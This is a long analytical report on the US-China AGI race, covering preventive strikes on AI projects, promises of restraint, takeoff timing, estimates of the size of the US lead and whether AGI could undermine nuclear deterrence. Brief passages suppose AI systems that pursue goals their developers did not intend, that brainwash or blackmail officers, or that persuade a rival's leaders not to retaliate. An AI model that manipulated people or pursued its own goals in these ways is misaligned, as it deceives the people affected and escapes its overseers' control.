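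Root then adds three complications in turn: "wonder weapons" that might follow a breakthrough, repeated rounds of play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. This is unexpected for repeated play, which in standard theory helps rivals cooperate because a state that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. In the illustrative game, that threat would deter any state that valued a payoff next year at least about a fifth as much as the same payoff this year. But the threat works only if the victim will still be able to punish the cheater in a later round. A state that expected a wonder weapon to settle the contest would have little reason to fear retaliation.

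The option to strike first makes things worse because waiting leaves the rival free to use it, as in Powell's account of preemptive attacks. Fear of the rival's sabotage can then turn into a motive for an attack that neither side originally wanted. (Root calls such strikes preemptive, though an attack on a laboratory would usually be preventive.)

In Root's analysis, cooperation returns only when the model includes dangers that build up as the race goes on, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, and AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. If these dangers become serious enough, the two countries may do better by agreeing to limit the technology. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that cooperation becomes more stable when countries think the downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first. Whether the race is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma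 therefore depends mostly on the value of winning alone, which game theory cannot determine.

Root's main result depends on the payoff from sabotaging a peaceful rival being higher than the payoff from leaving it alone. That might not be true if sabotage delayed the rival by only a few weeks and provoked retaliation.

### Promising not to use the advantage

A state that expected to win the race might try to remove its rivals' motive for attacking. Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could do this through restraint, by which they mean showing that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if its AI gave it the power to do so. They answer the objection that this would be a concession by pointing out that a war with a near-equal would do the United States great harm even if it won, and that at times during the Cold War it deliberately arranged its nuclear forces for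 stability instead of for winning a war.

Rivals would have two reasons to doubt an American promise of restraint. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to deter the United States today might mean little once AGI had made it far richer and more powerful. For example, a large sum of money held as a guarantee might look trivial after a period of explosive growth. The second, which they call the type shift problem, is that American intentions could change. A rival might believe the present administration but fear its successors. Even the same leaders could change their minds, and nobody knows how they would behave with this much power because no one has ever had it.

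States usually try to make promises believable by accepting some loss. A government can accept the loss at the outset, but an aggressive government would gladly do the same if it expected to dominate the world afterwards. A government can also arrange to suffer a loss only if it breaks its word, which theorists call tying hands. For example, a president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage their own country's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments normally punish such behaviour in later dealings, but a country that had been overpowered might not get the chance.

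Patell and Guest see more promise in changing what the United States is able to do. They use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for actions that would make it very difficult or impossible to trample a rival. They discuss some measures that would not need a major technical breakthrough, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications (the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave) and using hardware to prevent AIs from having certain capabilities. They also discuss rules on who may use powerful systems inside government, and changes to war powers. More speculative ideas include escrow and automatic degradation. All of these raise the question of how a rival would check them. A developer can easily publish an instruction in a model's specification, but whoever controls the model could retrain it, and American laboratories are unlikely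 to admit Chinese inspectors.

A promise of restraint looks more useful if the rival is uncertain. The rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to obtain one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. If the rival gives each of these an even chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three are true is about 12%. A partly convincing promise that halved only the last probability would reduce the combined chance to about 6%. With the other assumptions of the opening example unchanged, this would cut the nuclear risk the rival was willing to run from about 7% to about 3%. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, and if so the promise would only have to hold until then.

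Patell and Guest acknowledge that credible restraint is hardest when a rival is certain that the United States alone will obtain the new capabilities. In that case, it may need both heavy policy effort and technical breakthroughs. Restraint is thus more likely to work on a government that was already unsure of the danger than on one that is close to attacking.

### Deterring an attack or surviving it

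Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert attacks on AGI projects. A state can reassure potential attackers, protect its programme so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, or threaten to retaliate so that an attack looks likely to do the attacker more harm than good.

Protection includes hardening facilities, concealing them and making them easier to replace. It works whatever the rival believes about American intentions. But concealment increases the suspicion that makes leaders consider attacking. Hardening also takes time, and a rival that expects to lose its chance may attack before the work is finished.

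Threats of punishment work less well against cyberattacks and sabotage, because the attacker can deny responsibility. They are also hard to make believable against a limited attack, since a harsh response might seem disproportionate, and they do little to deter a government that thinks it will be subjugated if it doesn't attack.

In Mueller's account, reassurance includes rewards, such as transparency or agreements to share technology, meant to make the rival prefer the existing situation to a war. A rival that expects some of the benefits of AGI has less to fear from coming second. In the terms of Abraham and colleagues, *B* rises towards *A*. But by sharing the technology, the leader gives up part of the lead it was racing to obtain. It would also be hard to persuade American politicians who see the race as one that the United States must win.

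In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy based mainly on protection. They argue that the United States should prepare to get through the transition without a disaster, rather than try to win the race or slow it. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Like Burdette and Demelash, they also suggest dispersed and redundant data centres that no single strike could disable. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their approach resembles the mix of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience that another RAND analyst proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

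Katzke and Futerman observe that extreme secrecy would push a project into a few closely guarded places, which would leave it more exposed to attack. Dispersing the project would reduce that exposure but would probably make theft easier. A government that cared mostly about avoiding war might accept that risk, but one that cared mostly about staying ahead would be tempted to concentrate its best work in a few secure sites.

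Riding out the transition is also easier if it is slow. The United States would need years to disperse its data centres, and it cannot easily design defences against weapons that nobody has invented yet. If AI improved from human level to far beyond it within a few months, an adversary might have new weapons before the United States had defences against them. Resilience also does not reassure a rival that fears what the United States will do with AGI. If that rival could no longer stop the project by attacking data centres, it might give up or look for something else to attack.

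## Takeoff speed, size of lead and the time left to attack

A state that fears a rival's AGI can use force only while force would still work. The time it has to attack depends on how fast AI improves, how far ahead the rival is, and how long its own government takes to understand what is happening and respond.

### The window as a sum

Suppose a government starts counting from the day its rival's takeoff begins. It needs time to notice, time to become convinced that the danger is real, time to decide on an attack and time to carry it out. Meanwhile the leader is moving towards the point at which it is safe, perhaps because its AI can defend the programme or because it runs copies of its models in too many places for anyone to destroy. The window is the difference:

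window = time until the leader is safe − (time to notice + be convinced + decide + act)

Suppose a state takes one month to notice the threat, two to become convinced of it, one to decide to attack, and two to prepare and launch the attack, for a total of six months. Becoming convinced could easily take longer, since ministers would be considering war on the basis of disputed intelligence.

The size of the lead determines how much the state has to fear. Suppose takeoff multiplies the capability of a country's AI by 1,000 at a steady exponential rate, and the rival goes through the same takeoff later. If takeoff lasts *T* months and the lead is *L* months, the leader's AI will be 1,000^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the rival's when the leader's takeoff ends, up to a limit of 1,000. The table assumes the leader is safe from attack by then.

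| Takeoff | Lead | Leader's advantage at the end | Time to spare | Usable window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 1,000 times | None (5 months short) | No |
| 1 month | 12 months | 1,000 times | None (5 months short) | No |
| 1 year | 3 months | 6 times | 6 months | Yes, but the motive is weaker |
| 1 year | 12 months | 1,000 times | 6 months | Yes |
| 10 years | 3 months | 1.2 times | 9½ years | No clear moment to act |
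| 10 years | 12 months | 2 times | 9½ years | No clear moment to act |

If takeoff lasted one month, a government that needed six months to respond would have to start five months before takeoff began, based on a forecast. It could try to shorten its response by preparing its weapons in advance and planning to strike at the first warning. If that cut the response to two weeks, it could act in time, but it would have almost no chance to check whether the warning was false.

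A one-year takeoff with a long lead is the most dangerous combination, because the lagging government has both a strong motive to attack and time to do it. With a short lead it has the same six months to attack, but it might reasonably expect to catch up. The leader might then be tempted to attack to preserve its monopoly. A ten-year takeoff leaves plenty of time to attack, but waiting another month never looks much worse than attacking now.

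These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the leader became safe from attack halfway through a one-year takeoff, the window for attacking would disappear. An attack also has to delay the leader long enough to matter. A state that is twelve months behind and sets its rival back by six months is still six months behind. How long a strike would delay a programme is a separate question.

### Would a rival notice in time?

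Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS analysis of MAIM, thinks China would probably have time to respond to a takeoff lasting months to years. A much faster takeoff might catch China unawares, and in a much slower one the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. He argues that a sudden jump would be surprising because AI has improved fairly steadily so far, though a large algorithmic breakthrough could cause one.

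A government can notice a rival's AI progress more easily than it can become convinced of what that progress will lead to. Delaney points out that spies can track what a laboratory is doing, but they can't tell their government how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power. He estimates a 70% or so chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, and notes that the Chinese establishment may find such speculation hard to accept.

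Even a convinced government might not know when to act, because an AI project has no definite point at which it becomes intolerable. The obvious red line is self-improving AI, but AI can take over research gradually. Delaney notes that the United States could also expand its data centres and training runs in small steps, none large enough to provoke a response. He replies that vague threats can still deter, as when Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft. He adds that China could make its limits known by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time for negotiation. This gradual escalation requires a slow enough takeoff, because each step uses up some of the time left to attack.

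Delaney also gives a 60% chance that China, if it expected to be disempowered, would delay American AI by at least six months through some form of attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Combined with the 70%, these give his overall estimate of about 25% that MAIM describes what will happen. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These figures are one analyst's judgements, and the attacks they cover include cyberattacks as well as bombing.

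### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

Government tests in 2026 put two Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the same model with earlier American ones on 70 short hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of five months. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on those tasks. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take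 a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as an American model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lead in hacking seems to have shrunk. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills. Its comparison is also between closed models and "open-weight" ones, which anyone can download, rather than between countries.

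The gap in months also depends on how analysts count it. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, since January 2026. But the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, a rate at which eight points would take about seven months. The frontier may have moved faster than its trend during that period, or the counting method may explain the difference. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that laboratories release models at intervals, so an analyst has to compare the lagging model with the next one above it, the next one below it or a line drawn through them all.

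Other measures make the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. That figure compares their ratings on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The ratings were 1,503 and 1,464, which means that people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. The test measures which answers people like, and is weak evidence of which model could do a year's research.

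A single release can also upset the consensus on the size of the lead. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, American officials had taken comfort from estimates that the US led by six to twelve months. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued China had caught up. In CAISI's cyber tests, however, Chinese models were improving but still consistently behind, The Decoder reported. CAISI based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the score has a wide margin of error. By November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap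 might grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese laboratories close about half of that gap through distillation (summarised in Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*).

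Compute affects the time left to attack because a takeoff driven by AI systems doing research would depend on how many copies of a model a country could run, and benchmarks compare only single models. If China stole the best American model but had a sixteenth of the compute, it could run roughly a sixteenth as many copies. An American lead of six months on benchmarks could therefore widen during takeoff. Benchmarks also cover only models that outsiders can test, so they would miss a stronger model that a laboratory kept to itself.

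Leaders may not act on the measured lead anyway. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's strengths in areas that matter little to frontier AI keep Americans believing that it is catching up. A government that misjudges its lead in this way will also misjudge how much time it has left to attack.

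### Is AI research speeding itself up?

A shorter takeoff is more likely if AI is already accelerating its own development, but Epoch AI's index shows no clear sign of this. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The rate has been 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If AI were making research much faster, the line should have started to bend upwards.

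This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because equal steps on a statistical index may not be equal steps in usefulness, and AI's help might be offsetting the growing difficulty of the research. The steady trend is therefore compatible with AI speeding up its own development somewhat, but it is evidence against a runaway process so far.

AI models' cyber skills have improved faster than expected. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded the earlier projections. The faster improvement could come from AI helping to build AI, or from heavier training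 on programming. An outside government watching these figures would see rapid progress but couldn't tell whether takeoff had begun.

### Is ambiguity or speed the danger?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps bases her argument for a faster and more open race on this kind of uncertainty. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how one state's efforts to protect itself can frighten another that can't tell defence from preparation for attack. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply unsure of each other. She expects the problem to be worse with AI because it is harder to observe than missiles. She also hopes that AGI itself could help stabilise relations between rivals by simulating crises and showing leaders how an opponent might read their moves.

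Miles Brundage thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, too quickly for the kind of deterrence, diplomacy and military contacts that took years to make the Cold War fairly stable. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that a conflict grows before leaders understand it. As evidence that AI companies are cutting corners, he points out that they sometimes used to hold back finished models for months and now usually report days or weeks of outside testing.

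Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they make different assumptions. Kreps supposes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that rivals can observe benchmark results and the scale of training. Brundage's forecast is for 2027. Kreps's "faster" could still mean a decade, which Brundage would probably consider slow. They also worry about different periods, since she mainly wants to shorten the unclear time before AGI, while he fears sudden change once AI is powerful. A short approach to AGI followed by a gradual takeoff would address much of what worries them both, but nobody knows how to arrange it.

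The main question is whether rivals can see each other's progress. Kreps's argument depends on progress being open as well as fast, and she concedes that a state that opens up may lose ground to one that doesn't. If Brundage is right that competition encourages corner-cutting, it may encourage secrecy too. Openness also doesn't always calm a rival. In the sum above, it shortens the time a government needs to notice and be convinced. That helps the government discover that its fears are exaggerated, but also gives it longer to attack if they are not.

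### Verification and the final sprint

A game-theoretic model by the economist David Tan suggests that the effect of openness could change as a race goes on. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, "preemption" means deploying AGI before a rival does, not attacking it. Two states decide when to deploy a system of value *V*, at a cost *I*. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise both states suffer a loss *D*. If it is safe, the state that came second gets a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are:

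deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), π = 0.5, *I* = 1 and *D* = 10. A state prefers to go first if *V* is above 2, but deployment is worth its risks only if *V* is above 12. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". Raising *D* to 100 leaves the first threshold at 2 and moves the second to 102, so a worse disaster widens the region without slowing the race.

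Tan then considers inspections that show each side how close the other is to deploying. Early on, they would show that the rival is far from deploying, so the leader could take its time over safety. Near the end, a state that learned its rival was almost ready might rush out an unsafe system. Tan does not derive this argument from the equations, which have no term for what one state knows about the other.

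A small addition supplies one. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will deploy if the state waits, and suppose nothing happens if neither deploys. With *S* = 0, the state goes first if

*V* > [*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*]/π

With the same numbers, the threshold is 11 when inspectors estimate *q* at 10%, and 3 when they estimate it at 90%. Accurate inspection therefore restrains both states early in the race and hurries them at the end. In the formula, the disaster cancels completely only if *q* is 1 and the rival is certain to deploy, so Tan's result relies on a strong assumption.

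In Tan's model, states can only deploy or wait. A real state that was behind might have nothing ready to deploy but still be able to attack its rival's data centres, and the inspectors would have told it that it was running out of time to do so.

His remedy is to combine inspection with a share of AGI's value for the loser. In the example, that share would have to be about 45% to bring the race into line with the two states' joint interest. The winner would have to hand over this share after becoming the stronger power, when the loser would have little means of forcing it to.

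## Nuclear deterrence and other reasons to expect no preventive war

A government that considers attacking a rival's AGI project usually fears that it will lose its independence if the rival wins the race. James Fearon's bargaining theory explains how such a fear can lead to war. But in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the fear is misplaced for any state with well-protected nuclear weapons. To escape nuclear retaliation, the winner would need AGI that let it either destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them in flight. Fearon considers both unlikely. If he is right, a state that lost the race could still destroy the winner's cities, so it would have less reason to attack beforehand.

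### Destroying every weapon at once

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained that seawater blocks radar, so a navy has to listen for submarines across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. They added that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

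AI could help find submarines by combining sonar with magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls and satellite radar that picks up faint wakes. The defender could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines under water, or keep its submarines near home. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them. During part of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked noisy Soviet submarines quite well, but never well enough for a disarming strike. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous.

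Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide under bridges and in tunnels. AI seems more likely to help find these, because the United States probably collects more satellite images than its analysts can examine. A model trained on pictures of the launchers could greatly shrink the area that an attacker had to bombard. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers and moving the real ones under cloud cover.

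To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker has to merge reports from many imperfect sensors into one picture of where every weapon is. Edward Geist of RAND, whose *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) Fearon draws on, argues that this problem may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so quickly with the number of objects that even a quantum computer couldn't finish it. Defenders can make it harder by adding decoys. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he might not go that far. Intractability proofs often concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and an attacker might accept a good approximation.

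But a good approximation may not be enough. The table shows an attacker's chance of destroying every target if it has the same chance against each one and the results are independent.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 targets | All of 100 targets | All of 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Real results would be correlated. A decoy that fooled the system once might fool it every time, and a sensor that found one submarine might find them all. So the attacker would know less about its chances than the table implies.

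The attacker also couldn't test its plan for a disarming strike. Air traffic control is complex too, but its operators run it every day and learn how often it fails. The strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to defeat it. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success, because its simulations would depend on assumptions that nobody could check.

Tan gives a formula for how confident an attacker would have to be. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *V* the value of success, *I* the cost of the strike and *D* the loss from retaliation. The strike is worth making only if

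π > (*I* + *D*)/(*V* + *D*)

If *V* = 10, *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the attacker needs a 92% chance of success. If *D* = 1,000, it needs 99%, which in the table would require 99.9% reliability against just ten targets. Tan contrasts this with the AGI race, in which he assumes the winner would dominate its rival completely and no second strike would restrain it. Fearon rejects that assumption. If the loser keeps its arsenal, the winner still has to take *D* into account when deciding how to treat the loser.

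Some strategists think a first strike doesn't have to destroy every enemy weapon. In the "damage limitation" view, which has long influenced American policy, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons would be very valuable. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists disagree, because the surviving 10% would still devastate the attacker. AI might well make it possible to destroy 90%, and a leader who thought that was enough would need much less from AGI than Fearon supposes.

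An attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a second strike, though it would probably only buy time for other attacks. Some governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically. Fearon proposes isolating command networks more rigorously from outside systems. He offers no defense against an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail officers, but he notes that a country facing one might have more serious problems than nuclear weapons.

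### Stopping the missiles

A missile launched from Russia or China would reach the United States in about half an hour. In that time, defenders might have to track hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and tell the warheads from the decoys. If interceptors stopped 99% of 300 warheads, about three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5%. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

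Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy country, perhaps along drug routes, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, which Fearon attributes partly to Russian fears about American missile defences. On this account, Russia responded to worries about its second strike by seeking another way to deliver warheads instead of attacking the United States.

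Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, offers the most detailed reply to this part of the argument. He says that a disarming strike has been impractical because it costs too much, and that AI could change this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses a spending race. If automated engineering cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the defender could easily afford more interceptors. He adds that the leading state could launch enough radar satellites to find submarines by their wakes, use lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres down, and follow the submarines with underwater drones.

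His example leaves out decoys. If each missile carried ten cheap decoys that the defender couldn't tell from the warhead, the defender would need 11 interceptors costing $1.1 million in total, and the missile would again be slightly cheaper than the defense against it.

The expected fall in costs is also uncertain. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 31% and 51% of their budgets on building and launching, and nearly all of the rest on research and administration. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require cutting the cost of building and launching by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks some of that cut is possible, because makers of specialised components also spend heavily on research and testing.

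The leading state would also need to keep its lead while it built and launched all this equipment, and its rivals would see the work under way. Winter-Levy worries more that AI could suddenly get better at analysing data a state already collects, because rivals might not notice. He and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, but they accept that a very fast takeoff could outpace the defenders' countermeasures and create "windows of vulnerability".

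Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are also unsure whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power. They note that warheads are simple and that no one can hack a submarine's missiles over a network. But a government that feared for its arsenal might give more officers the power to launch, or build systems that fired automatically unless somebody cancelled the launch at regular intervals. It might also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. These measures would preserve deterrence but make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Fearon agrees that some countermeasures would be dangerous, so his argument is more reassuring about deliberate war than about accidents.

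### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon also asks what a state could do with the enormous wealth and conventional strength that AGI might bring. Before nuclear weapons, the bigger, stronger or more skilful side usually won a war between great powers. Nuclear weapons changed this because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, a point that Fearon takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A serious crisis between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger opponent.

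North Korea is Winter-Levy's main example. It has 7% of the population of the United States, and before nuclear weapons it would have needed a strong ally to avoid being almost helpless against a determined great power. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion too dangerous, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, he told 80,000 Hours, and still can't make it give way on matters it considers vital. If such an advantage doesn't let one country dominate another, the economic growth that AGI might bring probably wouldn't either.

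The example proves somewhat less than Fearon wants. North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles, as he acknowledges, so its security doesn't depend on nuclear weapons alone. And the United States can't reliably find and destroy all of North Korea's warheads. The case shows that wealth doesn't overcome a second-strike capability, but it doesn't show whether AGI could remove one.

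The auction model also allows for nuclear crises over AGI. The risk grows with how much each side cares about the dispute, and a government that considered a rival's project a threat to its survival might bid very high to stop it. In the bargaining models, a second-strike force that survives makes war more destructive and the shift in power smaller, but a government still decides whether to attack based on its own estimates of both.

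Losing the race could also badly hurt a state without leading to its conquest. Goldstein and Salib expect that a state with AGI would be better at winning proxy wars, in which neither side usually threatens to use nuclear weapons. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but might no longer be able to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. That would be a serious loss for a country with allies all over the world. It is a much weaker motive for war than the prospect of subjugation, though some American leaders might see it as the end of the United States as a great power.

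The leader might also disarm its rival gradually. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an online forum, argues that a state with a large technological lead could probably carry out a disarming strike, but could not be certain enough of success to take the risk. It might instead take away the rival's power in steps too small to justify nuclear retaliation, or use AI to persuade the rival's leaders not to respond. In Fearon's auction, the rival can resist by raising the risk whenever a step affects something it considers vital, but only if it recognises that step when it comes.

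### Genius, speed and factories

The United States and China would be hard to defeat even without their nuclear weapons. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, written for Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, Weisiger (2025) argues that even a perfectly intelligent commander would often lose, because good generals avoid being predictable. If a general tosses a coin to choose between two roads, even a flawless strategist who must block one in advance will guess wrong half the time.

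Great victories have also depended on luck. When Germany conquered France in 1940, its army could have been cut off if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. Weisiger thinks an AGI might find the best available plan, but that carrying it out would still be a gamble. New military AI might also make basic mistakes that an enemy could exploit. Today's AI has such weaknesses, though future systems may not.

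Speed would help more, for example by directing drone swarms faster than people could respond. Weisiger replies that enemies adapt. In Ukraine, both sides use jamming and nets against drones, and any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other's first target. An army with AGI would have to keep replacing its equipment, so its factories would limit what it could do. Even a decisive victory might not produce the intended political result, as the United States learned in Afghanistan and Iraq.

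AGI would also have to become part of weapons and organisations before it had any military effect. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, another Perry World House essay, compares AGI to electricity and computers, which changed war only after armies built them into other equipment. Fearon makes a similar point about drone swarms. However good the design, people still have to build the factories, train the units and settle thousands of disagreements about how to use the drones.

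Such delays weaken the motive for a preventive attack, because rivals can agree on a settlement more easily when power shifts gradually. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at almost the same time. They also think leaders would be too unsure of the size and duration of any lead to take drastic action.

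All of these arguments draw on technologies that people had to develop and introduce themselves. An intelligence explosion might shorten the delays by automating design work and eventually factories. Rendall and colleagues report a more radical objection, that people speculating about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon thinks this kind of argument is unproductive, because if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research at once, by force if necessary. His point is a good reason to ask for specific mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms people can describe today are the only ones possible.

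### Disbelief and the Cuban precedent

A leader who doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to go to war over it. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that this complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war. Weisiger expects AI to destabilise international politics only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about how soon it will matter. But a government that ignored a rival's project for years might change its mind after one alarming demonstration. It would then have less time to act and would have made fewer preparations, so it might have to choose between a hurried attack and none.

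Even a leader convinced of the danger would have to justify attacking a nuclear power for doing research. Data centres are also used to run chatbots and design medicines, and the leader might have no evidence to show a sceptical public that they were dangerous. As a counterexample, Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba.

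The crisis only partly supports their point. President Kennedy rejected an immediate air strike on the missile sites and chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev time to back down. Kennedy also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. He had photographs of the Soviet missiles, which are far better evidence of a threat than a data centre's high electricity use. The precedent suggests a government alarmed by a rival's AI might begin with threats and limited pressure, while accepting some chance of nuclear war.

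### Fear of a disarming strike

Karl Mueller thinks deterrence usually works, but his point that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI also applies to the belief that it could enable a disarming strike. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues note that fear of such a strike could lead a state to attack even if Fearon is right that such a strike is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly warn that the mere impression of such a capability might undermine nuclear deterrence.

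Public claims could feed such a fear. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes AI that makes the oceans "transparent", locates mobile launchers and builds a shield against missiles. It distinguishes a state that dominates below the nuclear level from one with a "strategic monopoly" that leaves its rivals at its mercy. A foreign planner may not know whether the American government shares these expectations. Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI, though companies looking for investors have an incentive to do so.

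A state that fears losing its second-strike capability can build more launchers, decoys and submarines instead of going to war, and Fearon thinks nuclear history suggests it will. That would usually be safer than attacking a nuclear power. But it takes time, and Pimpale argues that a state far behind in AI could find each new missile silo more expensive than the weapons its rival builds to destroy it. Its next option would be to disrupt the rival's AI programme, and it would have to do so early.

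Fearon thinks a planned first strike is less likely than a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. AGI could make such a crisis worse even if neither side wanted to attack the other's AI research. A dispute over something other than AI, such as Taiwan, might turn into a preemptive nuclear war because one side believed its rival's new AI had found its submarines.

### Attacks below the nuclear threshold

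Nuclear weapons are better at deterring invasions and massive bombing than small or hidden attacks. Mueller is certain that some attacks on AI projects would be too subtle, limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, although neither side would know exactly where the threshold was. A government might corrupt a training run or damage a power station and expect at most a similar attack in return. A state that was losing the race might welcome that exchange, since it would lose a weaker programme than its rival would.

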